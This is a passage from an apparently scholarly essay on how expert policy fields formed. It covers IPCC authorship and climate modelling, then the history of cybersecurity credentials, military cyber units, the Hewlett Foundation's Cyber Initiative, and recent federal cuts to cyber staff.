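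The whole group's doctorates were also concentrated in a few universities. Harvard and Berkeley had awarded 8 per cent of them, and six universities had awarded 16 per cent. People from Harvard were especially common in the two chapters on international cooperation and national policy, while those from Stanford were more common in the chapter on emission paths.

The panel's rules do not mention what the last two rows of the table show. When the report's authors first met in July 2011, the organisers asked them to look for gaps in the literature and consider how to fill them before the deadline of October 2013. One lead author objected that the panel should not skew research in this way. The 17 people who wrote the chapter on farming and forests published an article together in 2013, and for four of them it was their only work cited in the report. Detlef van Vuuren, a Dutch modeller, had 73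 publications in the reference list, nearly all published after the previous assessment.

Hughes and Paterson infer that the panel now helps to create the field it assesses, and that IIASA can act as a gatekeeper to it. The first inference is safer. They chose the 44 for being cited and connected, so those traits are not findings. Only 62 of the 275 people surveyed replied, so the percentages for the core group rest on few respondents. The panel also has an ordinary reason to invite experienced, prolific people back, because it needs people who will finish the report. But the method didn't guarantee that the core would be veterans, or that so many of them would have passed through IIASA.

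In *Organising Policy-Relevant Knowledge for Climate Action*, Cointe, Cassen and Nadaï (2019) reached a similar conclusion from the modellers' side, finding that the modellers organised themselves into a community while they prepared emission scenarios for the fifth assessment. Van Vuuren, van Beek and colleagues (2020) give a more favourable account in *Anticipating futures through models*, crediting the models' breadth and the modellers' own efforts to be useful to policymakers. Van Vuuren, the modeller with 73 citations, knows the history at first hand and has an interest in how it is told.

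### What came late, and who kept it waiting

The panel has been slowest to address adaptation, the adjustment of farms, cities and coasts to a changed climate. It published technical guidelines on the subject in 1994 and is only now revising them, for the seventh assessment. Its reports included little research on justice or the politics of climate policy until the fifth. Petersen records that readers of the fourth report, in 2007, were still asking for studies of ethics, culture and citizen participation.

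Founders who were physicists and energy modellers would plausibly have left these subjects until last, but the governments that commissioned the reports may also have wanted that order. They wrote the 1992 convention around the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, which made emissions the main thing to negotiate. In 2015 they asked the panel for a special report on 1.5°C of warming, and modellers produced its emissions paths. Petersen thinks governments' line-by-line approval of the summaries also limits which disciplines get into them, because delegates resist all but uncontroversial statements about social behaviour or policy choices. Report authors' nationality may matter as well. Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that ties between an author and a government from the same country can bias a report, and they test this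 on governments' comments on the latest summary about cutting emissions.

Adaptation may also have lagged because it is hard to measure. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so people can add up tonnes, trade them and price them. Nobody has a comparable unit for a sea wall in Bangladesh and a drought-resistant seed in Kenya. This would have held adaptation back whoever had founded the field.

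Money probably mattered too, though its effect is hard to separate from that of other factors. In Callaghan and colleagues' count, adaptation was 2.2 times as common among the IPCC's citations as in the literature as a whole. The panel's authors took more interest in the subject than researchers in general did, so they are unlikely to have been the main obstacle by then.

Sea-level rise is a better test, because it lies within physical science, where money was less scarce and measurement was possible. The fourth assessment projected a rise of up to 59 centimetres by 2100, excluding any faster melting of Greenland and Antarctica. At the approval session in January 2007, Petersen, then a delegate, wanted the authors to estimate a worst case for that melting, using evidence from the distant past, when seas had sometimes risen by several metres in a century. The authors preferred results from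 their models, which could not yet represent the melting, and would say only that they could not give an upper limit. The panel did not publish a plausible upper estimate, of 2 metres, until 2021.

Here a government asked the question, and the experts answered it according to their habits. One delegate's diary is thin evidence, and caution about a number that nobody could model was defensible. But the episode suggests that governments had a large say in which questions the panel took up, while the founders' methods determined what counted as an answer. That pattern also fits the economists.

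### The seventh assessment, short of one government

Fewer than 10 per cent of the roughly 100 people who wrote the IPCC's first report were women, according to Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*. Women make up 46 per cent of authors for the seventh report, up from 33 per cent for the sixth, and 51 per cent of the seventh report's authors come from developing countries or economies in transition (IPCC, 2025). *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) counts authors by where they work and puts the latter share at 42 per cent, still a record. Of the 59 authors working in Britain, 28 are citizens of other countries.

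Neither count sorts the authors by discipline, but their affiliations are some indication. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, has the most authors, with 13, which may help correct the neglect of farming that Callaghan and colleagues found. IIASA has seven. Members of Earth System Governance, a network of scholars who study environmental politics and institutions, are lead authors on the chapters about how well adaptation is going and how to speed it up.

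The largest change is in the role of the United States. In 2025 its government missed a session of the IPCC for the first time since 1988, nominated no authors and paid nothing. Over the panel's history it had provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions, some $67 million. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the panel and the 1992 convention (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). The panel has no procedure for leaving, so in practice the order means staying away and not paying. The working group on cutting emissions, where American universities had been prominent, also lost its support office when NASA ended the contract. NASA also abolished the post of chief scientist, which had been held by Kate Calvin, one of the group's two leaders.

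American universities and research institutions bypassed their government by forming the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, which took over nominating authors, according to the American Geophysical Union's *Call for Experts for Upcoming IPCC Work*. As a result, 55 of the authors work in the United States, down from 74 for the sixth assessment but more than in any other country except Britain. Only one came from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, compared with eight last time, and that person has since retired.

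Philanthropists have taken on costs the state used to pay. Chris Field, a former leader of the working group on impacts, told Carbon Brief that several foundations now pay for American authors' travel. Michael Bloomberg and other donors promised to cover the American share of the convention secretariat's budget, about 22 per cent of its core funds. In the 1980s private money paid for the field's meetings before governments supported it, and now it is replacing money from a government that has left. It still does not cover everything. Berwyn (2026) reported in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* that authors working on the new reports published an open letter in November 2026 warning of a funding crunch.

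The panel's difficulties matter less to people looking for work in the field than they would have in 1992, because carbon prices have since created new kinds of employers. Since 2005 the European Union has required power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne they emit and to pay an accredited verifier to check the count, which gives engineers and auditors steady work. Universities have also opened schools of sustainability that teach across departments, including Stanford's, which opened in 2022 with $1.1 billion from the investor John Doerr and his wife, Ann. Bjurström and Polk blamed separate university departments for part of the panel's trouble in combining disciplines, so these schools may eventually change who is available to write its reports.

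The dispute over the seventh report's timetable also affects which disciplines' latest findings governments will have before the 2028 review of the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in asking the panel to publish its volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions after the review, according to Carbon Brief. If the panel agrees, negotiators in 2028 may have a new report on the physics of the climate but nothing equally new on adaptation or the cost of cutting emissions.

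## Cyber, 1967 to 2013: certificates and technicians without a policy field

Computer security never lacked employers the way arms control did. Defence agencies were paying people to protect shared computers by the late 1960s, and from 1994 practitioners could sit an exam to prove their competence. The subject took much longer to develop a policy community of people whom officials could hire to work out what governments, software companies and users owe one another when computers are insecure.

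### Locked rooms and shared machines

Early computer owners protected secret files by locking the computer room. That stopped working in the 1960s, when time-sharing let many people use one machine at once, some of them from distant terminals. A panel of computer scientists discussed the security risk at a conference in 1967. According to *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (Slayton, 2021), the panel was also the first public acknowledgement of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping service.

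That October the Pentagon's research agency formed a task force on protecting classified files in shared computers. Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND, chaired its 11-member steering group. Five worked for the Defense Department or the CIA, five for contractors such as RAND and Lockheed, and one for a university. The task force also had a policy panel under an NSA official, but "policy" meant rules about clearances, file labels and the approval of machines.

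Ware (1970) explained in *Security Controls for Computer Systems* that a computer system is harder to secure when its users can do more. A user who can only look up entries in a file poses little danger, but one who can write any program can search for errors in the software that keeps users apart, and software that complex always contains errors.

Officials classified the report, so until 1975 few people outside defence agencies and their contractors could read it. Arms control's founding texts of 1960 and 1961, by contrast, were on sale in bookshops. Ware's report was still used in teaching for many years, and about thirty years later *Ware to Start?* recommended that university courses on computer security begin with it.

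The NSA and the Air Force next paid computer scientists to build a machine that provably enforced its own security rules. The scientists never managed it, but the contracts produced a community of specialists in government, industry and universities. These specialists noticed that hardly any customers were asking for secure computers, and at their suggestion the NSA began grading commercial systems. Testing was slow and expensive, and few buyers insisted on a good grade until a 1987 directive required federal agencies to use systems with at least a modest grade for national security information by 1992. Slayton cites evidence that this raised standards across the market.

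On 2 November 1988 a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, disrupted the internet, then mainly a research network sponsored by the Defense Department. Within three months the government was funding a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to diagnose attacks and help others start similar teams. The nuclear laboratories and the armed services soon had their own. The teams gave technicians steady work, and the rising number of incidents they counted helped them ask for more money.

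The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) came closer to a policy programme than anything before it. Its committee argued that most buyers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one, so vendors had little reason to improve. It compared a careless computer owner on a network to a polluting factory. It also complained that government research had concentrated on keeping data secret and had neglected how to prevent improper changes to data and keep systems running. The committee wanted Congress to charter a private, non-profit Information Security Foundation that would write security principles, evaluate products, track incidents and train people. The foundation would have employed people working on the civilian side of the problem, but Congress never chartered it.

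### A certificate modelled on the accountant's

Practitioners had meanwhile started creating their own credential. *The Paradoxical Authority of the Certified Ethical Hacker* (Slayton, 2017) traces it to auditors of companies' data-processing systems. In the mid-1980s, when hackers were making headlines, William Murray, a leader of the auditors' society, proposed a qualification similar to the Certified Public Accountant so that employers could tell professionals from amateurs.

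In 1989 the auditors and several other computing societies formed the consortium now called ISC2. One founder, Hal Tipton, had been the first director of computer security at the manufacturer Rockwell International, according to iTnews' *Hal Tipton, Father of CISSP, dies at 89*. Because no one yet held the certificate, the consortium recruited people with security experience to write its exam. In ISC2's *My 35 Year Career and Being a CISSP* (2024), a practitioner recalls applying to help after being told to find a way to secure a government financial system.

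The consortium agreed on a body of knowledge in 1992 and launched the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) exam in 1994. ISC2 (2024) counts nearly 50 holders in the first year and more than 165,000 thirty years later. Candidates now have three hours to answer 100 to 150 questions on eight subjects, weighted according to ISC2's *CISSP Certification Exam Outline*.

| Subject | Weight | Typical matter |
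|---|---|---|
| Security and risk management | 16% | Company rules, legal compliance, ethics |
| Asset security | 10% | Classifying and handling data |
| Architecture and engineering | 13% | Secure design, encryption |
| Communication and networks | 13% | Protecting traffic between machines |
| Identity and access | 13% | Who may log in to what |
| Assessment and testing | 12% | Audits, trial break-ins |
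| Operations | 13% | Monitoring, responding to incidents, recovery |
| Software development | 10% | Finding flaws in programs |

Candidates also need five years of full-time work in at least two of these subjects, though a degree can replace one year, and they must promise to follow a code of ethics. The certificate therefore went to people whom employers had already hired to do this work. The exam covered a good deal of the law that companies must obey, but there was no reason for it to cover what the law should be.

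Employers liked the code of ethics as much as the exam. Slayton writes that for many of them the CISSP helped "civilize" highly skilled technicians. Steve Akridge, who retired from the Navy in 1995 as a chief cryptologist, found that companies wanted proof he could deal with business problems. The National Academies' *Approaches to Professionalization*, from a 2013 study, suggests that certificates are most useful to employers such as small firms with no security expert, which have trouble judging applicants. The Pentagon added to the demand with a directive on the qualifications of its security staff. The National Academies committee read the directive as requiring the CISSP, while ANSI's *ISC2 Certified Information Systems Security Professional* describes a list of preferred certificates that included the CISSP.

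Slayton's main subject is a rival certificate, the Certified Ethical Hacker, which training companies were selling by 2003. Entrepreneurs created it because they saw a market, whereas sociologists often expect members of an occupation to create credentials to control who enters it. The entrepreneurs drew authority from their military customers and from the mystique of hackers, but many hackers replied that the courses taught only well-known tricks. The certificate helped people get jobs, but it did not settle who was an expert, and no government agency gave it the kind of monopoly that the American Medical Association has enjoyed.

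The CISSP was better respected, but its authority had limits too. Some participants in the National Academies' workshops said they left their certificates off their CVs because their colleagues rated experience more highly. Two federal organisations disagreed about certifying the specialists who testify in court about digital evidence. One wanted them all certified to make them more credible, while the other discouraged certification because a lawyer could use a failed exam to discredit a capable witness.

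### Warriors who did not fix computers

Military strategists came to the subject by another route. In 1993 John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, two political scientists at RAND, published "Cyberwar Is Coming!", which argued that victory would increasingly go to the side that knew more about the battlefield and could disrupt its enemy's information and communications. Breaking into computers was only a small part of what they meant by cyberwar, and one of their models was the Mongol army. The Pentagon's secret directive on information warfare, issued in December 1992, also contained little about computer networks. In 1995 sceptics at the Pentagon joked that information warfare was "computer security with money".

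That year the Air Force created a squadron for it. Its commander, Colonel Walter Rhoads, was a fighter pilot who recalled that nobody "knew what a cyber warrior was". Half of his first ten people had a background in computers or networks. In April 1996 members took a three-day course on computer networking. The squadron found no suitable military training, so it then bought commercial courses. Members had to do defensive work before they could join the attackers, which made defence the junior job. At an exercise in 1998 the attackers copied the day's orders for air missions before the defenders' own side had sent them out. The Air Force disbanded the squadron that year to save money.

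Companies owned most of the networks that the armed forces relied on. William Gravell, a Navy captain who ran the Joint Staff's information warfare division, found that the companies' executives and lawyers did not want to hear that they were engaged in warfare. By 1995 his office had become the Information Assurance Division.

In June 1997 about 25 NSA staff, playing the enemy in an exercise, broke into the computers of several major commands. Some of the people they targeted gave out passwords over the telephone. The organisers had set aside at least two weeks for the exercise but stopped it after four days. The Pentagon responded by creating a joint task force with 19 posts, of which ten were for operations officers, five for intelligence and four for communications. The task force's operations chief said in 1999, "We don't fix computers," and the armed services resisted giving it the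 work of preventing break-ins.

Slayton distinguishes two kinds of expertise in this history. People who attacked, or who detected and chased intruders, could present themselves as fighters and gained rank and careers. Those who installed patches and managed passwords mostly stayed in support roles, although their work prevented more harm. In 1999, Air Force investigators reviewed the previous year's most serious intrusions and could call only 13 per cent definitely unpreventable. Most had happened because people ignored rules or warnings.

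In October 2008 the NSA was the first to detect a breach of classified networks. In June 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, announced US Cyber Command and planned to put the NSA's director in charge. From late 2012 the command set training standards for 133 teams with more than 6,200 people. The Army created a cyber branch in 2014, after reformers had struggled to work around tensions in its culture, according to *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* (2025). By then thousands of people had careers in military cyber operations, but only the few who decided when to use the teams had policy jobs.

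### The commission of 1997

Civilian officials took up the problem partly through the same agencies. In July 1996 President Clinton set up a commission on critical infrastructure, meaning the power grids, banks, pipelines and telephone networks that increasingly depended on computers. According to the Department of Commerce (1997), his order provided for ten members from the federal government and ten from outside it. But the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection's *Critical Foundations* (1997) lists 13 of the 20 commissioners with federal employers, five of them at the NSA, the CIA or the FBI. The other seven included people from AT&T, IBM, a railway association and a Californian power company.

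They found no sign of an imminent attack, but concluded that the country had to view its infrastructure "through a national security lens". Since private companies owned most of it, they proposed a partnership in which each industry would share information about attacks with the government. They also wanted security education at every level and a policy office in the White House. Route Fifty's *Report offers recipe for net protection* (1999) reported that the FBI, the Commerce Department and other agencies had opened new security offices since the report.

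The commission had sought advice from CISAC, Stanford's arms control centre, which later trained Wilson. *Workshop on Protecting and Assuring Critical National Infrastructure* (Soo Hoo, Malpass and colleagues, 1997) records two days of discussion there in July 1997, which the commission and the Livermore weapons laboratory supported. The participants identified two market failures: companies shared too little information and spent too little on research. They thought insurers might push companies towards better security, but that nobody understood the risks and liabilities well enough to price a policy. The partnership dealt mainly with the shortage of information and left companies free to decide how much security to buy.

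### Seven universities, then 444

Universities were slow to teach the subject, and the NSA tried to speed them up by approving programmes that met its standards. It designated the first seven Centers of Academic Excellence in May 1999. One was James Madison University in Virginia, where members of the Pentagon's new task force took courses. The scheme gave universities with no reputation in security a credential that employers recognised, and let the NSA, itself a large employer, influence the curriculum.

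By July 2024 there were 444 designated institutions, but employers could learn little from the designation. Researchers examined 100 of the institutions and found that the amount of cybersecurity students had to take varied widely between them, according to Washington State University's *Cybersecurity education varies widely in US*. Certificates were the most common offering, and most programmes were in engineering and computing departments.

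*Cybersecurity Study Programs* (Vykopal, Švábenský and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 101 leading universities in 24 countries and found only 45 programmes with "cyber" in the name. Seventeen were American, and the NSA had validated six of those. Most of the 45 gave too little space to law, policy and risk management, though the main curriculum guidelines have called for such subjects since 2017. The survey relied on websites and course catalogues, so it may have missed some teaching, but the result fits a subject that engineers had taught to future technicians.

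### Where the privacy lawyers went

Ware was concerned with personal privacy as well as military secrets. In *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls* (Ware, 1970), he warned that a company running a data bank for profit might neither know nor care what its clients did with personal files, and that the government might have to regulate. He then chaired a federal advisory committee whose 1973 report laid the basis for the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits what federal agencies may do with personal records.

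One of computer security's founders also helped to found American privacy policy, yet the two communities grew apart. Employers explain the split better than founder influence does. Defence agencies paid for work on secrecy and intrusion, while privacy work went to lawyers in campaign groups and company legal departments, and in Europe to new data protection authorities. By the mid-2000s privacy specialists had their own professional association and certificates. The two groups met in the 1990s over the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device whose keys the government would have held, but mostly as opponents.

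People who protected infrastructure tended to discuss privacy as a legal obstacle. The commission's chairman, Robert Marsh, told the Stanford workshop about a state whose privacy laws made it harder to screen employees for sensitive posts. In Slayton, Muller and colleagues (2024), *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise*, the historian Aaron Gluck-Thaler argues that the priorities of states and corporations disproportionately shape the forms cybersecurity expertise can take.

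Some questions, such as who should pay when software is insecure, did not fit the work of any of these employers. Suppose a company could remove a flaw before release for $1 million, and leaving it in would cost each of its 10,000 customers $200 in staff time to install a patch later, or $2 million in total. Customers cannot see the flaw when they buy, so the company gains nothing by fixing it unless a court or regulator makes it bear their costs. Security professionals learn to install the patch properly and cyber warriors learn to catch whoever exploits the flaw, but neither group has much reason to ask why the company could sell the flawed software.

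There was a reasonable argument against making software companies liable for security flaws. A licensed engineer can say with some confidence that a bridge will stand under stated conditions, but the National Academies committee pointed out that nobody can do the same for software, which also has to withstand intelligent attackers. Strict liability might punish companies for flaws that nobody could have found. A rule covering only flaws that were already well known would avoid much of that difficulty. A few economists and engineers studied such incentives and held a regular workshop on them from 2002, but no agency employed people to do so as their main job.

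There was also no obvious place to discuss whether the NSA should report a flaw it found to the manufacturer or keep it for spying. The agency was responsible for both protecting American systems and breaking into foreign ones, and it made such decisions in secret. Strategists outside government wrote more about whether nuclear-style deterrence could work in cyberspace than about this question. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor and Certified Ethical Hacker, leaked documents on the agency's surveillance, and privacy lawyers, engineers and security officials had to argue about the same programmes in public. In 2014 the Hewlett Foundation decided that too few people could follow all sides of such an argument.

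## Cyber, 2014 to 2026: one foundation pays for a field and leaves

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a private grant-maker in California, spent $163.6 million between 2014 and 2023 to build the cyber policy community that defence agencies and certificate exams had not produced. Its Cyber Initiative is probably the best-documented attempt to build a policy field on purpose. Historians usually have to guess what a new field's patrons intended, but Hewlett's staff wrote down their aims at the start, hired outsiders to check the results after two years and again at the end, and published the findings.

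### The proposal of March 2014

On 27 March 2014 three staff members, including the foundation's president, Larry Kramer, asked the board for $4 million a year for five years for a cyber programme. The foundation could afford it because its nuclear security programme, one of the funders that arms control lost in that decade, was about to end. The staff members told the board that the two programmes were otherwise unrelated.

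Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer (2014), in *A Proposed Cyber Initiative*, described people who worked on overlapping problems without a common vocabulary. Officials said "cybersecurity", many engineers said "computer security", and most companies said something like "information security" or "infosec". The differences came partly from habit and partly from disagreement about whether spies, hackers or foreign competitors were the main threat. Most people the staff interviewed could name only one or two thinkers they might discuss an idea with, usually the same ones. Few people combined technical knowledge with political skill.

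The Pentagon reportedly planned to spend $23 billion on cyber from 2014 to 2019. Hewlett's $4 million a year would be about a thousandth of the Pentagon's planned yearly cyber spending. But many officials told Hewlett's staff that little or none of the government's money paid for thinking about long-term policy. Think tanks got their small cyber budgets mainly from companies, which encouraged them to study how government action would affect industry. Independent campaign groups mostly worked on consumer privacy.

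Hewlett's staff thought it was too early to know which policies were right, so they did not propose to back any. They wanted experts from different professions to debate who should govern the internet and what information companies and governments should be able to see. One interviewee compared the subject to nuclear security before Schelling and others developed a general theory of it. Several others worried that defence officials were already applying nuclear ideas to computers without thinking about the differences.

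The staff also warned the board that government and industry might not want independent research, that experts from different sectors might not want to meet, and that other foundations might stay away.

### Three universities and 337 smaller grants

The Hewlett Foundation announced the initiative as a $20 million commitment over five years. But that November it gave $45 million to MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, in equal shares, as Schaffhauser (2014) reported in *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy*. Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats* reports that the initiative was renewed for another five years with a further $50 million.

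The final evaluation, Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), gives the totals behind this breakdown.

| What Hewlett paid for | Amount |
|---|---|
| MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, one grant each | $45 million |
| Four colleges serving minority students, 2022 and 2023 | $20–24 million |
| 337 other grants, averaging about $270,000 | $88–92 million |
| 74 contracts for consultants and other help | $6.6 million |

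After 2017 the foundation gave larger and longer grants to a few "anchor" think tanks instead of small grants to many. The anchors included the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the free-market R Street Institute, the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which works mostly on AI.

Hewlett came to define cyber policy broadly, to include encryption, surveillance, privacy, internet governance and net neutrality (the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike) as well as security. This put the privacy lawyers back in the same field as the engineers, at least in name. It also let grantees keep studying what they already knew about and call it cyber policy, so some of the field's early growth was probably existing work under a new label.

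### Officials who do not read papers

In 2016 the Hewlett Foundation hired a consulting firm, Camber Collective, to find out whether its grants were connecting experts with one another and with officials. *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016), the firm's report, draws on interviews with more than 30 people, about half of them grantees. The firm promised the interviewees confidentiality, and some spoke bluntly.

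Officials said they had no time for research. One former official described working 20-hour days, reading little beyond threat assessments and classified papers, and relying on about 20 trusted acquaintances. Others said that when they needed outside advice, they called a friend and asked for two or three names. Every former policymaker in the sample had deep reservations about academic work on cyber, although the sample included only six people from government policymaking. They complained that academics did not know how government worked or what the classified evidence showed.

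Davis had described much the same problem in Eisenhower's Washington, where a few scientists with clearance did most of the advising. In cyber, a former government post served the same purpose as clearance. Technicians had been able to sit certificate exams for more than twenty years, but officials had no credential by which to judge whether a lawyer understood computers or an engineer understood legislation. An expert at one of Hewlett's three main universities said there was no common path into the field. This person was influential, well connected and multidisciplinary, as the foundation wished, but could not get tenure because no department fitted the work, and would never advise a student to follow the same career.

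Influence therefore stayed with a small group. Interviewees complained that well-known experts agreed to brief officials on subjects they knew little about instead of passing the request to someone better qualified. The consultants acknowledged that some of this was envy, but they heard it often enough to consider it a valid concern. People in seven interviews named the Cyber Loop, a members-only online group that included past and present White House officials, as one of the best places to exchange information. Existing members had to recommend new ones, which helped build trust but made it hard for outsiders to join.

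Hewlett's programme officer, Eli Sugarman, became one of the main connectors. He was a lawyer who had worked on international security at the State Department, according to *Eli Sugarman*, a biography from the hackers' conference BSidesLV. He introduced grantees to one another so often that one of them struggled to follow up all the leads. The foundation took no position on policy, but its staff had a good deal of influence over who met whom.

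Conservatives were among the outsiders. Interviewees thought the network leaned left, and those on the right said even its best work hardly reached Republican policymakers. Their example was *Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 MIT report arguing that giving police special access to encrypted messages would make everyone less secure. The consultants finished their work the month Donald Trump won his first presidential election, and urged Hewlett to find more credible grantees on the right. R Street later became one of the anchor think tanks.

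Hewlett's neutrality may have helped it pay for people on both sides, but several grantees thought it had a drawback. They said officials would listen politely to an expert and then do nothing unless the public was pressing them to act. One listed having something to propose as the last step to influence, after stirring up public opinion and getting to know the right people. The interviewees were divided on whether the foundation should pick issues to promote, and the consultants advised against it for the time being.

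### Fellowships and half-million-dollar grants

The 2016 interviewees rated fellowships very highly. Almost all thought placing an outsider in a government office gave the office knowledge it lacked and gave the outsider contacts and an understanding of how officials make decisions. Hewlett supported Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student, for 18 months in the enforcement division of the Federal Communications Commission, where he believed he was having more impact than before. In 2024 he became the Justice Department's first chief AI officer.

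Mayer was already well known when he took the fellowship, so we can learn little from his career about what a placement would do for an ordinary graduate. Some interviewees thought a fellow needed at least 18 months, and that isolated placements would hardly change an institution. The consultants suggested placing about 20 fellows at once. Most interviewees would have recruited engineers, because they believed it was easier to teach an engineer policy than to teach a political scientist to write code.

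Mid-sized grants also seemed to do better than the largest ones. Harvard's Berkman Center, which studies the internet, spent half a million dollars or less on a group of academics, campaigners, journalists, company staff and intelligence officials who met for seven or eight hours at a time. In February 2016 the group published *Don't Panic*, which argued that encryption would not cut investigators off from information because many other devices now collect data. The paper led to press coverage and testimony in Congress. Each of the three big university grants was at least 30 times larger. The consultants found their results less clear, though they counted MIT's *Keys Under Doormats* among the successes. Many interviewees wondered why Hewlett had put most of its money into universities.

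After two years this comparison was hardly fair, because a one-year project has to produce something within the year, while a new degree course may not have a single graduate by then. Half of the network-building grants had not yet produced a written report. The consultants acknowledged this, and asked whether any university in so young a field was ready to spend that much money well. Several of the prominent people they interviewed had not heard even of *Don't Panic*.

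### More graduates, few jobs

By 2023 the universities looked like a better investment. According to Informing Change, enrolment in Hewlett grantees' cyber programmes had risen, other universities had started programmes of their own, and more people were graduating each year with some training in both technology and policy. Many interviewees expected the university centres to outlast the grants.

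But demand for these graduates was still low. The government had created several offices that might hire them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks and advises companies that run infrastructure such as power grids and pipelines, opened in 2018. A National Cyber Director joined the White House in 2021, and the State Department opened a cyber bureau in 2022. CISA mainly needed technicians, though, and the two policy offices were small.

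Apart from the fellowships, Hewlett had done much less to increase demand for experts than to increase their supply. Some of the better programmes in other fields, such as Manne's seminars for judges and the Hartford Foundation's work on medical licensing exams, had done both. Cyber policy had no licensing exam and no body that could set one. In 2014, Hewlett's staff had hoped that industry and government would begin funding its grantees within five years.

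Grantees also told Informing Change that technical and policy experts remained divided, though less than before. The survey by Vykopal and colleagues, published two years after the initiative ended, supports their account, but it would have missed policy courses without "cyber" in the title, which Hewlett may well have funded. The foundation also commissioned Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, one of the centres created with its money, to compare interdisciplinary courses.

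Think tanks were in more trouble than the universities. Informing Change could not say whether the ones Hewlett had supported would have enough money to last. Other foundations had been slow to follow, as Hewlett's staff had feared in 2014. Some interviewees thought the large early grants may have made other funders think the field did not need them, and that Hewlett should have invited them in as partners at the beginning.

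### What grantees can and cannot testify to

Informing Change interviewed the foundation's staff, some of its grantees, consultants who worked on the initiative, and other funders. The firm also used survey data, internal reports and earlier studies of the field. Its list of interviewees does not include employers who might have hired the graduates, or the officials the field was supposed to advise.

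Grantees are good witnesses to how the money worked. They know whether a grant paid for a new researcher, whom they met at a workshop, and whether anyone in government called afterwards. One told the evaluators that their organisation would not have entered the field without Hewlett. Grantees' complaints are more credible than their praise, because people who depend on a funder have little reason to invent complaints. The lasting split between technical and policy people was one such complaint, which makes it one of the more reliable findings in the evaluation.

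Grantees can't know what would have happened without the money. Suppose enrolment in cyber policy courses doubled at ten universities, three of which had grants. The three would truthfully say that the grants had paid for their new teachers, but the other seven grew just as fast without them. Perhaps all ten were responding to the same headlines, or perhaps the seven were copying the three, in which case the comparison would hide much of the grants' effect. Interviews at the three universities could not show which explanation was right.

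Any of several major incidents could have persuaded a dean to open a cyber programme without a foundation's help. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen the records of more than 20 million people from its personnel office, and in 2016 Russian hackers interfered in the presidential election. Two destructive programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world in 2017, and in 2021 an attack by criminals shut down the pipeline that supplies much of the East Coast's fuel. Interviewees in 2016 already thought the network had become better connected and more influential over the previous two or three years, which is too soon for the university grants to explain much of the change.

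In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, Hewlett Foundation staff called the programme "indispensable" but conceded that this was hard to prove. Asked whether the grants had created a wave of interest in cyber policy or merely ridden one, they wrote, "The best answer is that we did both." Public alarm probably accounts for much of the growth in student numbers. Hewlett has a stronger claim to credit for the meetings, fellowships and independent research posts, which companies and defence agencies had shown little sign of paying for.

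### After the exit

Hewlett made its last cyber grants in 2023. Berkeley's centre had already widened its work to include AI security, and it helped run a national network of clinics in which students advise local organisations on computer security. Google promised the clinics more than $20 million that year. The money gave universities a reason to keep teaching the subject, but it came from a technology company, the kind of funder that Hewlett's staff had thought likely to narrow researchers' questions.

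Stanford's case shows that the field faced political as well as financial danger. Its Internet Observatory, part of the university's Cyber Policy Center, had studied false claims about elections. Conservative groups sued, and Republicans in Congress demanded its records. By mid-2024 most of its leading staff had gone and it had given up research on elections. The 2016 consultants had worried that conservatives would ignore a network they thought leaned left, but had not foreseen that conservatives might attack it.

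Government jobs then became scarcer. The second Trump administration began cutting federal staff early in 2025, and cyber specialists were losing jobs by February (Morrone 2025, *Cyber job cuts continue to cause chaos in D.C.*). CISA went on to lose about 1,000 people, roughly a third of its workforce (Bhakta 2026, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*). In August 2026 five Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked Congress's auditors to study the effects (Geller 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*). A month later Democrats introduced a bill that would require CISA to work out what staff it needs (Starks 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*).

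Hewlett's policy graduates do not have to report where they work, so it is hard to say how many lost or missed a job through these cuts. Records are much better for students on CyberCorps, a federal scholarship. Most of them trained as technicians, but their experience shows what can happen to people who prepare for a single employer.

### Scholars in debt to an employer that stopped hiring

CyberCorps began in 2001 with 31 students. The government pays for up to three years of a cybersecurity degree, with a stipend, and each student promises to do cybersecurity work for as long as the scholarship lasted. At least 70 per cent of them must go to the federal executive branch. Graduates must start work within 18 months and complete their service within five years, or repay the money with interest. Georgetown University's *Application Information* lists a stipend of $37,000 a year for graduate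 students, so someone who studied there for two years and did not complete the service could owe $74,000 before tuition.

This arrangement worked well for more than twenty years. The National Science Foundation's *CyberCorps Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) counts 5,341 graduates by October 2025 and lists the employers that hired the most of them.

| Employer | CyberCorps graduates, 2001–2025 |
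|---|---|
| Navy, Air Force and Army | 933 |
| National Security Agency | 846 |
| MITRE, a non-profit contractor | 355 |
| Sandia National Laboratories | 207 |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | 142 |
| CISA | 135 |
| FBI | 113 |

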